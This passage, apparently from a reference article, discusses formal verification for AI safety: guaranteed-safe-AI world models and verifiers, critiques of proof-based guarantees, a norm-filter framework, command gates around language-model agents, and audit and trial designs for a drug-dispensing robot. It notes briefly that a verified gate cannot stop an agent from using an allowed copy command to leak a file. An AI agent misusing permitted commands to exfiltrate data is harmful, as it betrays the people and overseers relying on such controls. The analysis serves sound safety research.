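This works well for assumptions whose failure the machine can detect from its own data, such as the assumption that its comparisons never form a circle. It can't detect a missed allergy this way, because an allergic patient's record without a flag looks like the record of a patient with no allergy. A monitor could compare the flag with the patient's past prescriptions. If that caught nine in ten of the missed allergies, one wrong dose would remain. The monitor would catch none of them if the flag and the prescription history were both copied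 from the same faulty form.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), proposed extending this approach to advanced AI in general. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The system can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can check the network's proposed actions.

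This responds to Fetzer's point by making the world model an explicit part of the argument that people can examine, but the argument then depends mostly on that model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs give strong guarantees only about symbols, that threats such as engineered viruses involve biology too complex to model accurately enough, and that nobody can measure the initial state of the physical world completely enough.

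Supporters can answer that a world model need not be exact. It may include more possible outcomes than will ever occur, and a plan that is safe in all of them is safe in the real one. This argument is persuasive for a bounded task, such as keeping a drug dispenser within a dose limit. For an open-ended task, a model that includes enough outcomes to be trustworthy may rule out almost every useful action, while a model that includes fewer may omit the outcome that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for weaker and stronger versions of each part of their proposal, so it does not depend on complete certainty.

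The published proofs about ethical choice give some idea of how far a proof is from real behaviour. Bremner and colleagues needed about three days of computing to cover three options and a handful of comparisons. Faster computers and AI systems that write proofs can reduce that time, but they cannot show that the proof's model of the world is accurate.

Later frameworks have the same difficulty. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that changes a machine's proposed action as little as possible while reducing its violations of a set of norms. The filter relies on an estimate of the machine's situation, so it can approve a harmful action if the estimate is wrong. It also balances the size of the change against the size of the violation, and leaves some violations in place if they are given a low weight. The framework addresses uncertainty, but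 its results so far are only illustrative.

### Agents with norms written in prose

The norms of an agent built on a language model are often written in ordinary prose, such as "work only on the systems you have been authorised to test", which leaves no ranking or formula to verify. Engineers can still verify a gate around the model. If the gate runs only commands on a fixed list, a checker can treat the model as part of the environment, let it request any command, and prove that no command outside the list gets through. The proof covers which commands the agent can run but not its purpose in running them, because the same copy command can back up a file or leak it.

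### Evidence that would link a proof to conduct

For the drug robot, a hospital could audit 10,000 doses against allergy tests that do not rely on the robot's own sensor. The figures in the example give these expectations if the dispenser is reliable:

| Result for an allergic patient | Expected number | What a different number would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, drug withheld | 490 | The sensor is better or worse than in earlier tests. |
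| Not flagged, drug given | 10 | The sensor is better or worse than in earlier tests. |
| Flagged, drug given | 0 | The installed system does not match the verified model. |

A single case in the last row is enough to show that the theorem does not hold for the machine. Counting only wrong doses would mix this failure with sensor failures. The hospital should also count the patients who had no allergy but were refused the drug by the robot.

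For robots that move among people, researchers could publish the model's predicted success rate before a physical trial and then run enough trials to test it. A few demonstrations are not enough, because even 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%. The trials should also break the assumptions on purpose, for instance with a "person" who changes direction or walks faster than the robot. Since a proof covers one version of the program, engineers need to repeat it after every update to the verified part. An update to the sensor can change how many patients receive the wrong drug without affecting the proof, so it requires a new audit.
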